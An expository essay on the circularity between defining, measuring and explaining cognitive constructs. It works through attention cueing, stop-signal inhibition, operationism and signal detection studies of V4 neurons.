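# The bootstrapping problem in explaining attention and other cognitive constructs

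## What a cognitive construct is and why explaining one starts in a circle

Cognitive scientists try to explain mental capacities, such as attention and memory, by finding what in the brain produces them. Before they can look, they have to decide what counts as attention and how to measure it. The bootstrapping problem is that the reasons for accepting a measure often come partly from the explanation that the measure is supposed to help find. The spatial cueing task, one of the simplest experiments on attention, shows how this happens.

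### The spatial cueing task

A participant looks at the centre of a screen and should keep their eyes there throughout. An arrow appears at the centre, pointing left or right. About a second later a target, such as a small square of light, appears on one side, and the participant presses a key as soon as they see it. On 80 per cent of the trials with an arrow, the target appears on the side the arrow points to (a valid cue), and on the other 20 per cent it appears on the opposite side (an invalid cue). On some trials a plus sign replaces the arrow, and the target is equally likely to appear on either side (a neutral cue).

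The psychologist Michael Posner developed the task in the 1970s. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, scored it by two subtractions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant takes 250 milliseconds on average to respond after a valid cue, 270 after a neutral one and 310 after an invalid one. Then:

- benefit = neutral − valid = 270 − 250 = 20 ms
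- cost = invalid − neutral = 310 − 270 = 40 ms

Researchers usually interpret the benefit as what the participant gains by having attention in the right place when the target arrives, and the cost as what they lose by having it in the wrong place. Real results are about this size. When twelve volunteers responded to letters on either side of the centre, Posner and his co-workers found mean response times of 249, 266 and 297 ms, a benefit of 17 ms and a cost of 31 ms.

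Differences this small could have mundane causes, and the design addresses two of them, hand preparation and eye movements. Participants pressed the same key wherever the target appeared, so they could not have been readying one hand more than the other. In earlier work that tracked the eyes, movements of more than one degree occurred on fewer than 4 per cent of trials and did not affect the costs and benefits. Psychologists call shifting attention without moving the eyes covert orienting.

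### The terms

The computer in this experiment records a key press and its time, and the researcher infers attention from them. Attention is therefore a *construct*, a property or capacity that researchers infer from behaviour or other signs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which is about tests of personality and ability, defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A *capacity* is something that a person or animal can do, such as favour one part of the visual field over the rest. A *task* is the arrangement of stimuli, instructions and permitted responses that an experimenter uses to try to engage a capacity.

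An *operational definition* states the task and the score that will count as a measure of a construct. For example, HED's *Posner Spatial Cueing Task*, an entry in a current catalogue of laboratory tasks, states that differences in response time between valid, neutral and invalid cues "index covert spatial orienting". Researchers can run an experiment from such a definition, but they usually mean more by the construct than the task and score. Cronbach and Meehl used the example of hunger, which an experimenter may measure by the hours since an animal last ate. If hunger means a need of the tissues, however, an animal that has spent those hours running is hungrier than one that has slept through them, even though both get the same score.

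A *task model* connects the score to the construct. It is the set of assumptions about how a task engages a capacity and how that capacity produces the recorded response. The idea comes from *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022), which calls it the model of the task performance. A task model for spatial cueing might assume that the participant understands the arrow and moves attention to the side it points to, and that attention speeds the handling of whatever appears there, so the key press comes early. On this model, an invalid cue delays the key press because attention first has to move across the screen.

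Using neutral trials as a baseline also assumes that a plus sign alerts the participant as much as an arrow does and differs only in giving no direction. If it alerted people less, the neutral time in the invented example might rise from 270 to 285 ms. The benefit would then grow to 35 ms and the cost would shrink to 25 ms, even though attention had not changed. The total difference between valid and invalid trials would still be 60 ms, which is one reason to prefer the total when the neutral condition is in doubt.

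A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organized activities produce the phenomenon to be explained. For the cueing effect, the parts might be brain cells that register the arrow's direction, others that store the location it indicates, and connections through which these cells increase the response of visual cells to anything that appears there.

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure orders people or items when researchers repeat it. If the people with the largest cueing effects this week also have the largest next week, the score is reliable. *Construct validity* is how well evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A score can be reliable without having construct validity. In the standard task, an arrow that is right four times in five indicates where to expect the target as well as where to attend, so the task does not separate expectation from attention.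 A person with a reliably large cueing effect might direct attention very firmly, or might just be slow to recover from a surprise.

### The dependence in both directions

Suppose a researcher wants to find the mechanism of attention. She records brain activity while people do the task and looks for activity that goes with attention. She must separate the trials on which attention was at the target's place from those on which it was elsewhere, and she can sort them only by the task's arrow directions, instructions and response times. This is ordinary practice. Burnston's *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a standard framework in which categories such as attention are real kinds that exist in neural activity and explain behaviour, and in which tasks measure them. But any mistake in the task's measure of attention carries over into the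 explanation. If the cueing effect is mostly an effect of surprise, she will have identified the mechanism of surprise as the mechanism of attention.

So researchers looking for a mechanism need a score that marks when attention is present. In 1980, Posner and his co-workers had to justify treating the cueing effect as such a score, because there was a rival account of their results. Perhaps participants simply demanded less evidence before pressing the key when something seemed to happen on the expected side. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, this is called a lower criterion. Such a change would not require a special attentional system.

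Posner and his co-workers replied first with behavioural evidence. If participants were just using whatever they knew about the target, then knowing in advance which letter was coming should have helped them too. It did not, as mean times were 267 ms for the expected letter and 270 ms for an unexpected one. Participants also could not prepare well for two separate places at once, which they should have been able to do if they could set their demands for each place independently. These are good arguments, though the researchers conceded that none of the results disproved the rival description.

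They also cited recordings from the scalp and from single brain cells, which had shown stronger electrical activity in the first 100 ms after a signal when the subject was prepared for its location. Because this difference appeared so early, they took it to suggest that attention alters the incoming evidence itself, not only the standard for judging it. They were using a finding about mechanism to support a claim about what a score measures.

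However, the recordings also depended on tasks. The attended place was where researchers had told people to attend in the scalp studies, and where a monkey was about to move its eyes in the single-cell studies. Researchers could call the stronger activity an effect of attention only because they had already accepted an instruction, or a coming eye movement, as a sign that attention was there. In a later paper, *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, Posner, Cohen and Rafal infer covert shifts of attention from how efficiently people detect a target. They list three ways researchers had measured that efficiency: response time, the chance of detecting a very faint target, and changes in the electrical activity that the target induces. The same neural response can thus serve as a measure of attention and as part of the mechanism that explains it.

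Francken and her co-authors find this pattern across cognitive neuroscience. To find out whether two tasks engage the same capacity, researchers often ask whether the tasks engage the same mechanism. But to say what belongs to a mechanism, and when two mechanisms are of the same kind, they have to know which capacity they are trying to explain. Francken and her co-authors do not regard the circle as hopeless, since researchers can return to the choice of tasks and choose different ones.

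Cronbach and Meehl had described a fortunate case of this kind as a "bootstraps" effect, in which a rough standard helps to pick out a measure that then replaces it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and they would have discarded it otherwise. Once the scale was established, they trusted it over the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, the psychologist looked for a problem at school or in the teachers' judgment. The example is less reassuring than Cronbach and Meehl make it sound, because a psychologist who explains away every disagreement with the teachers will never learn from them that the test is at fault. Checking the test requires other evidence, such as how well the scores predict later learning.

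### Why it matters in the laboratory

Two laboratories that both explain "attention" may be explaining different things. For example, one might use spatial cueing and the other visual search, in which people look for, say, a red E among red Fs and green Es, and are scored on how much longer they take for each added letter. The first laboratory might find a brain area whose activity varies with the cueing effect, and the second a different area whose activity varies with the search times. One of them may have made a mistake, they may have found two parts of one mechanism, or "attention" may name two different capacities. We can't tell from the recordings which of these is true as long as each laboratory identifies its area by its own score.

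The same trouble can arise within a single task. Before 1980, several experiments had failed to find a clear benefit from knowing where a target would appear. Posner and colleagues suspected the designs, because most of the experimenters had looked only for a benefit and had told participants the likely location once per block of trials instead of cueing it on every trial. They tested both ways of giving the location on six volunteers, with four possible target positions. When they cued the location on every trial, they found a benefit and a cost. When the likely location was fixed for the block, they found a cost but no benefit, and twelve more volunteers gave the same result.

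They proposed that people do not bother to place their attention when nothing prompts them to, and admitted that they did not know why benefits should be more fragile than costs. They may well have been right about their participants, but the response times alone do not show it, and the remaining cost would ordinarily count as a sign that attention had gone somewhere. If one laboratory defined attention by the benefit and another by the cost, the first would classify the blocked trials as lacking attention and the second as involving it, and they would look for opposite things in the same brain recordings.

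Agreeing on the cues is not enough either, because studies can still measure different things. In *Enhancement of perceptual sensitivity*, Bashinski and Bacharach (1980) kept the comparison of costs and benefits but measured how well people could tell a signal from its absence, whereas Posner's group had measured speed. The process that speeds up a key press by 20 ms may not be the one that makes a faint signal easier to detect.

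William James wrote in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "everyone knows what attention is". Hommel, Chapman and colleagues argued in *No one knows what attention is* (2019) that the word "attention" covers too many different abilities to name a single system.

Experimenters may agree on more than this contrast suggests. According to the encyclopedia article *Attention* (Wu, 2024), they share the working idea that a person who mentally selects a target in order to perform a task is attending to that target. People meet this condition when they watch for a light on the cued side, search for a red E, or repeat one of two voices heard through headphones. Experimenters in all these laboratories therefore have a common reason to say that attention is present. The condition does not establish how much of a response time is due to attention, or whether the same mechanism selects both places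 and voices.

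## How definitions, tasks and mechanisms depend on one another

A researcher can infer attention from response times only if she knows how one depends on the other, and she can't look at attention by itself to find out. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang called the general form of this difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means having to do with laws). It runs as follows:

- We want to know a quantity X, which we cannot observe.
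- We observe another quantity, Y, and infer X from it.
- To do so we need a law that gives the value of X for each value of Y, or X = f(Y).
- To test the law we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, and X is the quantity we do not yet know.

Chang's main example is temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book of that name, gives readings for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, which all agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Going from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 75 on the mercury thermometer are equal steps, but on the water thermometer the first is 21 degrees and the second is 31. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, researchers would need a thermometer they already had reason to trust. Using a gas leaves the same problem, because showing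 that a gas behaves as theory requires also seems to take a trustworthy thermometer, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains.

In spatial cueing, X is how strongly attention favours the cued side, Y is the difference in response time, and f comes from the task model. Suppose one group has a cueing effect of 30 ms and another has one of 60 ms. A researcher who knows only that the effect grows with X can say that the second group favours the cued side more, but not that it does so twice as much.

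Philosophers call the wider difficulty the *coordination problem*. It is hard to justify the link between an instrument's reading and the quantity it is meant to measure when nobody can check that quantity without such an instrument. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that psychology has advanced slowly partly because psychologists have not acknowledged this problem. Padovani (2026), in *The experimental psychology behind coordination*, finds a close analogue in psychologists' discussions of construct validity.

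### Measuring how fast people stop

Research on response inhibition, the capacity to hold back an action that is about to happen, shows how many assumptions can lie behind a law of the form X = f(Y). Researchers usually measure this capacity with the stop-signal task. A participant sees a shape and presses a key as fast as possible to report which shape it is. On about one trial in five, a tone sounds a fraction of a second after the shape appears, and the participant tries not to press. The longer the time between the shape and the tone, called the stop-signal delay, the harder it is to stop.

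When someone stops successfully, there is no key press to time, so *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* calls the time that stopping takes a "covert latency". Researchers estimate it with the independent race model, in which the shape starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process. The participant presses the key only if the go process finishes first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tone comes 250 ms after the shape and the participant fails to stop on 40 per cent of such trials. On ordinary trials, without a tone, the fastest 40 per cent of this person's responses take less than 480 ms. The researcher infers that the stop process finishes about 480 ms after the shape, just in time to catch the slower 60 per cent. The *stop-signal reaction time* is then:

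480 − 250 = 230 ms

If a person always takes the same time to stop, the chance of failing to stop at a delay d equals the chance that the go process takes less than d plus the stop-signal reaction time.

This calculation takes response times from trials without a tone and applies them to trials with one. It is correct only if the tone does not affect the go process, an assumption called context independence. If the tone slowed the go process by 30 ms, a stop process that finished at 480 ms would fail to stop only the responses that ordinarily take less than 450 ms. The researcher would estimate the finishing time as 450 ms and the stop-signal reaction time as 200 ms, so the participant would seem 30 ms faster at stopping than they are.

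Researchers can't observe the go process on a trial where the participant stopped, but they can observe the responses on trials where the participant failed to stop. The race model predicts that these responses should on average be faster than ordinary ones, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. They should be faster still when the delay is short. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, tested this on 860,568 trials from 675 people, in 25 conditions drawn from 14 datasets. They compared response times on failed stops with those on the trials immediately before, when no tone had sounded, so that gradual changes in a person's speed could not produce the result. If the failed stops were slower than the ordinary responses, the race model could not be right for those trials.

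On average, failed stops were slower than ordinary responses when the delay was under 200 ms, and seldom slower when it was longer. In one experiment designed to test this, 24 people completed trials with eleven delays from 0 to 500 ms, each used equally often. Their failed stops were slower than ordinary responses at 0, 50 and 100 ms, although only the result at 0 ms was statistically significant. People rarely fail to stop when the delay is short, so each condition provides little evidence. Only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a significant violation on their own, but the violation was clear when Bissett and colleagues analysed all 25 together.

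It also affects the scores. In the datasets that set the delay by each person's performance, as most laboratories do, about half of the stop trials had delays of 200 ms or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out the short delays, the estimated stop-signal reaction time fell significantly in 24 of the 25 conditions. If short delays only slowed the go process, leaving them out would have raised the estimates, so something else probably happens too. One possibility they raise is that both the go and stop processes are late. They also tested whether people stop faster when they have to stop on 40 per cent of trials instead of 20. In their data, only participants whose delays were mostly short did so, and the measure was least trustworthy for those participants.

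Most of these data came from the researchers' own laboratories, and results elsewhere are mixed. The participants in *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* also stopped faster when they had to stop often, but four separate checks, one of them taken from Bissett and colleagues, found no violation of independence. The paper suggests that its go task, pressing the arrow key that matched an arrow on the screen, may have been too simple to cause one. The results of *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* are consistent with this. When people had to compare numbers, their failed stops were clearly faster than ordinary responses for the easiest comparisons (483 against 545 ms) but not for the hardest (550 against 571 ms). With only 32 participants, the lack of a clear difference for the hardest comparisons is weak evidence that independence failed. Even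 so, a laboratory that changes the go task cannot safely assume that its old formula still works.

### The cycle of kinds

Even a good estimate of how fast people cancel a key press in the stop-signal task may not measure what researchers mean by response inhibition. Researchers connect this capacity with impulsiveness, addiction and everyday restraint, such as going home after two glasses of wine. They have adapted the task for monkeys, rats and sheep, and they also study response inhibition with tasks that have no stop signal.

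In the Simon task, for example, participants press a left key for green and a right key for red, wherever the colour appears. They are slower when green appears on the right. The usual explanation is that they automatically start preparing the hand on the side of the stimulus and have to interrupt that preparation. Researchers count this interruption as response inhibition, but one could equally say that participants are choosing between two responses and take longer when both are active.

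Francken and colleagues call the question of which tasks engage which capacities the *operationalization problem*. They argue that agreement between two tasks cannot settle it, because treating the agreement as confirmation already assumes that the tasks measure the same thing. This is a little too strong, since unexpected agreement between two scores would be evidence that the tasks have something in common. The common element might only be effort, though, and Francken and colleagues think that researchers group these tasks together partly because they all feel effortful.

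Even similar scores on two tasks can be misleading. *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition with a novel, open-source selective stopping toolbox* gave the same people a stop-signal task and an anticipatory task, in which they timed a movement to an expected moment and sometimes had to cancel it. The average stopping times were close, at 244 ms on the stop-signal task and 254 ms on the anticipatory task. The race model requires failed stops to be faster than ordinary responses. This was true of every participant on the stop-signal task but only 20 per cent of them on the anticipatory task, so the anticipatory average describes only those participants.

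Many researchers then turn to the brain and ask whether the stop-signal and Simon tasks share a mechanism. To answer that, they have to know when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Francken and colleagues call this the *abstraction problem*.

For example, Bissett and colleagues discuss two models of stopping. In one, the stop process suppresses the go process directly, and in the other, it blocks the input that the go process needs. Both models keep the go process from reaching the level at which the person responds, so a broad description fits both, but a more detailed description distinguishes them. If people used direct suppression in the stop-signal task and blocked input in the Simon task, recordings might show the difference, but they would not show whether it was enough to count as two capacities. There will always be some difference, because no two brains match cell for cell and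 each person's brain changes from moment to moment.

Francken and colleagues compare this with magnets. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but they become magnetic in different ways. Whether they count as one kind or three depends on what we want to explain. Similarly, a researcher who wants to explain how people hold back responses in general can group the two stopping mechanisms together, but one who wants to know why a drug impairs one task and not the other has to separate them. Either way, she must first define the capacity she is explaining, even though she was supposed to use the mechanisms to help define it.

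A researcher also has to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, which is called the *boundary problem*. An electromagnet does not work without a battery, but the battery is not obviously part of the magnet. Likewise, nobody can stop when a tone sounds without hearing the tone and remembering what it means. Hearing and memory might be parts of the mechanism of response inhibition, or they might be conditions it needs to work.

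Experimenters usually decide what belongs to a capacity by choosing a control task. *Rule-Guided Executive Control of Response Inhibition* analysed brain images from 23 adults who alternated between a stop-signal task and a "not-stop" task. The tasks looked identical on the screen, with the same signals in random order, but had different rules for responding to the stop signal. This careful design was meant to separate brain activity due to stopping from activity due to noticing a rare signal or recalling a rule. It also places noticing the signal outside response inhibition, and the researchers made that decision before they recorded anything. In Francken and colleagues' model of the stop-signal task, perceiving the signal is one of the things a participant must do to stop. Someone who wanted to explain why a driver brakes late at a red light might well count it as part of the capacity.

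Researchers thus rely on a description of the capacity and on further tasks to choose both the level of detail and the boundary, which brings them back to the operationalization problem. Francken and colleagues call this loop the *cycle of kinds* and conclude from it that researchers cannot revise psychology's list of capacities using brain data alone.

### Defining the capacity by the task

One way to avoid the cycle is to define response inhibition as whatever the stop-signal task measures. This is strict operationism, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. He produced pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he may never have intended this as a general theory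 of meaning. Psychologists nevertheless adopted operationism more enthusiastically than physicists did, as *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* recounts.

Bridgman held that different sets of operations define different concepts. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by the time light takes to travel were therefore different concepts, and strictly they should have had different names. By the same rule, the stop-signal task measures stop-signal inhibition and the Simon task measures Simon inhibition. This removes the operationalization problem, but it also means the two tasks cannot measure the same thing. A doctor also could not use a patient's stop-signal score to infer anything about the patient's self-control at home, because self-control at home doesn't involve performing the task.

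Bridgman allowed two concepts to share a name if their operations gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both operations could be used. Measuring length with a ruler and with a light signal can pass this test. The stop-signal and Simon tasks can't, because the stop-signal task measures how long it takes to stop a response, while the Simon task measures the delay caused by a conflict. There is no reason to expect these two times to be equal, even if both tasks depend on a single capacity.

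Defining the stop-signal reaction time as whatever the calculation yields also makes it impossible for a score to be wrong. Bissett and colleagues think that short delays contaminate the scores, but under this definition, leaving out those delays would produce a different quantity rather than a corrected score.

Bertrand Russell objected in 1928 that the principle has no natural stopping place. *Operationism again* reports his argument that if a ruler and triangulation yield different concepts of length, then so do two rulers, two people using one ruler, or one person using it at two different times. An operationist could reply that these are all the same operation, but then she must say which differences between operations matter. This is the abstraction problem again, applied to tasks instead of mechanisms. For example, she would have to say whether a stop-signal task with a tone and one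 with a visual signal are the same operation. Bissett and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in how badly independence failed, whereas shortening the delay from 300 to 100 ms made a considerable difference. They needed an experiment to find this out, and they had to think of both versions as attempts to measure the same thing.

These objections don't rule out a more modest use of operational definitions. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whose work Francken and colleagues cite, treats them as tools for developing a concept. A laboratory can adopt the stop-signal task as its working definition of response inhibition and drop that definition if it leads to poor results.

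### Mechanisms that only rename the phenomenon

The cycle can teach researchers something only if the mechanisms they describe contain more information than the tasks did. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that very often they do not. For example, psychologists explain why some stimuli attract more attention than others by appealing to the stimuli's "salience". But salience is the power to attract attention, so the explanation repeats the observation. Hommel makes the same complaint about the claim that people understand other minds because they have a right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain. The region's activity correlates with the ability, but this does not explain how anyone works out what another person believes.

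Hommel holds that a mechanistic explanation must specify the parts of the system and the processes that act on them, and show how these produce the behaviour. He finds that an influential model of effects like the one in the Simon task does not do this. The model sorts the effects into categories according to how the relevant and irrelevant features of the stimulus match the response. It assumes that the irrelevant feature activates a response, which experiments had already shown, without explaining how. Hommel prefers a theory that derives the effect from a general account of how people represent stimuli and their own actions. He helped to develop this theory, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But because it describes the representations and also applies to other tasks, it can at least be tested on those tasks.

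The original race model doesn't meet Hommel's standard either. It describes only when the go and stop processes finish, and leaves out what happens in them. That may be enough for a measurement, but "a fast stop process" doesn't explain why someone stops quickly. The later models, in which one process suppresses another or blocks its input, come closer to explaining this.

Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes a milder view of findings that link a brain area to a capacity. He calls such work "premechanistic" because it narrows down where and when a mechanism operates, which researchers need to know before they can describe it. His test for whether an account goes further is whether researchers could use it to alter the system's parts and produce a change they had predicted. A speedometer's pointer fails this test because, although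 one can predict a car's speed from it very accurately, it plays no part in making the car move.

Van Bree's view seems fairer, because location can be evidence. If stimulating a brain area impaired stopping but left people able to hear the tone, that would bear on the boundary problem. But if researchers know an area only by its activity during the stop-signal task, they can't use it to show that the task measures response inhibition.

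### When the circle is vicious

Philosophers who study knowledge have a simple example of circular reasoning that gives no support to its conclusion. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne who trusts her car's fuel gauge, although she has never checked it. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full, and from this she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

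Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so on this view she knows each time that the tank is full, and each further step in her reasoning seems legitimate. Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), argued that the same problem arises for any view on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. On such a view, someone could confirm that their colour vision is reliable by looking at a red table and noting that it looks red and is red.

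Philosophers disagree about which step is at fault, but the procedure is worthless as a test because Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck on full. A researcher does something similar if she finds a brain area that is active during the stop-signal task, names it the inhibition area, and then cites its activity as evidence that the task measures inhibition. She could defend any task that activates some part of the brain in the same way.

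Studying the brain can lead researchers to different tasks, so they can adjust their tasks, capacities and mechanisms to one another in successive rounds, much as Chang describes for temperature. Francken and colleagues say that the cycle of kinds, too, would be vicious if studying the brain only led researchers back to exactly the same question about tasks.

Francken and colleagues give the example of how expectations help people to see through visual noise. An experiment with lines and shapes suggested that the brain suppresses expected visual information. Work on illusory contours suggested instead that the brain sharpens its representation of that information. A third experiment used striped patterns, with people who had learned to connect sounds with what they would see, and its results supported sharpening. Francken and colleagues take this to have settled the matter for now.

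The example gives Francken and colleagues' argument less support than it needs. The third experiment used new stimuli and a new task. We can infer from it what happened in the first two only if all three engaged the same capacity, and whether they did is a question about the original tasks. Francken and colleagues concede in a note that the brain might use the other mechanism in other circumstances. If so, the third experiment established how people see striped patterns but did not settle the earlier dispute.

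Changing the task is not enough to make a circle harmless, because the same mistaken assumption can affect both tasks. If Roxanne fitted a second gauge of the same make, it might get stuck in the same way. Researchers also use the independent race model for the go/no-go task, in which people respond to one stimulus and hold back their response to another. If the model gave similar results for both tasks, this would do little to support the independence assumption, since it could be false in both.

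A new task is not always necessary, either. Bissett and colleagues found problems with stop-signal reaction time using data from the stop-signal task itself. They could do this because the race model predicts how quickly people respond when they fail to stop, as well as how often they fail. Similarly, Roxanne could tell that her gauge was broken if it still read full after 300 miles. She would still be relying on its readings, but combining them with her knowledge that engines burn fuel. A check is useful only if a bad measure could fail it, and a new task helps when it makes that failure more likely.

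By this standard, Francken and colleagues show that the cycle can lead to progress, but not that researchers whose tasks, capacities and mechanisms agree with one another have found the right ones. They acknowledge that a stable arrangement might have only "shallow coherence" compared with others that nobody has considered.

Research on stopping may be partway through a useful round of revision. Bissett and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for the slow failures. The first is that short delays are a special case, perhaps because people partly merge two stimuli that arrive close together. Researchers could then reasonably leave those trials out. The second is that the stop process varies in strength on all trials. When it is weak, it slows the response without preventing it, and the slowing is most apparent at short delays because the stop process has more time to take effect. In that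 case, leaving out the short delays would not solve the problem, and researchers would need a new model to estimate stopping time at all.

Both proposals are preliminary, and Bissett and colleagues tried them with parameters chosen by hand. But if the second is right, results from the stop-signal task would reveal a gap in the task's own score, which measures how fast people stop but not how forcefully, and someone might stop quickly but weakly. Researchers would then have to decide whether response inhibition means the speed of stopping, its strength or both, and they would have a new reason to ask which of these the Simon task engages.

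## How the choice of attention measure decides which neurons explain it

Posner and colleagues could not rule out that people respond sooner to a cued target because they require less evidence at the cued place. The same problem arises when researchers record from neurons. If a monkey detects more targets at a cued place, the neurons that become more active might be improving the evidence or lowering the amount of evidence the monkey requires. A researcher can't tell which from the number of detected targets alone, because it rises in both cases. She also needs to know how often the monkey reports a target that isn't there.

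### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that whatever appears at a location produces evidence inside the observer. The amount of evidence varies randomly from trial to trial and is larger on average when a target is present. The observer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. When a target is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. When no target is present, reporting one is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection.

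Let H be the hit rate (the share of targets that the observer reports) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of target-free trials on which the observer reports one anyway). The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not there is a target, then:

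- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence with a target and the average without one. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages. It is positive when the observer is reluctant to report a target and negative when the observer reports one readily.

Suppose a cue raises the hit rate from 0.69 to 0.84, and the false-alarm rate at the cued location is 0.16. What the cue did depends on the false-alarm rate without it:

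| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Uncued, if F is 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Uncued, if F is 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

If observers give false alarms on 31 per cent of uncued trials, the cue doubled their sensitivity without changing their criterion. If the rate is only 7 per cent, the cue hardly changed their sensitivity but made them more willing to report a target.

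The midpoint moves when sensitivity changes. If the average evidence without a target is 0, the threshold lies at c + d′/2. In the case where the cue doubled sensitivity, c is 0 both times, but the threshold is 0.50 without the cue and 0.99 with it, so the observer had to raise the threshold to keep c at 0.

### What a cue changes in people

Researchers have used these scores to ask whether a cue has one effect or two. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (2019), Banerjee, Grover and colleagues showed people four striped patches, one in each quarter of the screen, and a central arrow pointing to one of them. After 0.6 to 2.2 seconds, the patches vanished for a tenth of a second and came back. On three trials in four, the stripes in one patch had tilted. Participants pressed one of five buttons to report which patch had changed, or that none had. The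 researchers analysed data from 30 of the 37 participants and excluded the rest because their gaze had wandered.

The formulas above do not fit this task because they treat the decision about each location as independent, but someone who thinks that two patches changed can still press only one button. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used a model with a separate sensitivity and criterion for each location. In this model, the observer chooses the location where the evidence exceeds that location's criterion by the most, or reports no change if the evidence exceeds none of the criteria.

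Sensitivity was highest at the cued location and did not differ significantly among the other three. Bias, the readiness to choose a location, varied in steps with the probability of a change there, given the cue. The cue's effects on sensitivity and bias were uncorrelated, both across people and within individuals. If a single process raised both, the two effects should have been correlated, although noisy estimates can hide a weak correlation.

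Response times correlated with bias, not sensitivity. This complicates research on spatial cueing, which usually measures the effect of a cue by response time. Banerjee and colleagues used a different task from Posner's, and a correlation doesn't show what makes people respond quickly. Still, a laboratory that selects participants with large cueing effects in response time may be selecting those with the greatest bias towards the cued side. If it then looked for brain activity that varied with those effects, it could mistake the neural basis of bias for that of greater sensitivity.

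Bias toward a location can come from expecting a target there or from giving that location priority in a decision. Banerjee and colleagues devised another score to separate the two. The score varied with their estimates of bias but not of sensitivity, which supports their view that bias includes more than expectation. Both the score and the estimates depend on a model of how people ought to decide.

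### Rewarding monkeys for one change at a time

If sensitivity and criterion can change separately, researchers can ask which of them a neuron's activity varies with. Luo and Maunsell (2015), in *Neuronal Modulations in Visual Cortex Are Associated with Only One of Multiple Components of Attention*, first tested two monkeys on a standard attention task. The monkeys watched two locations for a change in orientation, and the researchers made one location more important by presenting more targets there, giving more juice for detecting them, or both. The monkeys detected more targets at the favoured location. Their sensitivity was higher there and their criterion lower, and the lower criterion accounted for most of the improvement.

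Luo and Maunsell then trained the same monkeys on a task in which the two scores could change separately. Two striped patches appeared together for a fifth of a second. After a short gap, one patch reappeared, and the monkey had to look at it if its orientation had changed. If it had not, the monkey had to keep its gaze still and wait for another patch, which always differed from the original. The researchers calculated H and F from the response to the patch that reappeared.

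They controlled the scores through the rewards:

- To change the criterion at a location, they altered the reward for a hit there relative to the reward for a correct rejection. When hits pay better, it is worth reporting a change on weaker evidence.
- To change sensitivity, they altered the total reward for correct answers at one location relative to the other. When one location pays better overall, it is worth telling changes from non-changes more accurately there.

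In each day's session, the experimenters adjusted both kinds of reward to make only one score differ between two conditions, and they succeeded in more than 90 per cent of sessions. The monkeys' scores changed at one location without changing in the same way at the other, so a general rise in alertness could not explain the results.

Luo and Maunsell recorded from V4, an area of visual cortex midway along the pathway for recognizing objects. Neurons in V4 usually fire more when a monkey attends to the place they respond to. Their activity followed sensitivity, although Luo and Maunsell had expected it to follow the criterion, because the criterion had accounted for most of the improvement in the usual task. The index of the change in firing rate averaged 0.060 in one monkey and 0.028 in the other when sensitivity changed, but only 0.006 and 0.002 when the criterion did, and neither of the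 last two figures differed reliably from zero. Two other established signs of attention in visual cortex also appeared when sensitivity rose but not when the criterion fell. Individual neurons became less variable from trial to trial, and pairs of neurons fluctuated together less.

V4 neurons, which many laboratories treat as a standard sign of attention, thus followed the smaller part of an improvement that those laboratories would have scored entirely as attention. The result is convincing partly because the researchers expected a different one. However, the study involved only two monkeys, and Luo and Maunsell acknowledge that a harder task might reveal some effect of the criterion in V4. They doubt it would be large, since the effect they measured was about a tenth of the effect of sensitivity.

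### Neurons that follow both scores

Some other part of the brain must have changed when the monkeys shifted their criterion. Luo and Maunsell (2018), in *Attentional Changes in Either Criterion or Sensitivity Are Associated with Robust Modulations*, looked for it in a region towards the front of the brain involved in holding information in mind and choosing actions. They trained two monkeys on nearly the same task and analysed 48 sessions, half for sensitivity and half for criterion. The visual neurons there fired more when the monkey raised its sensitivity and when it lowered its criterion. In both cases, the neurons' trial-to-trial variability and shared fluctuations fell.

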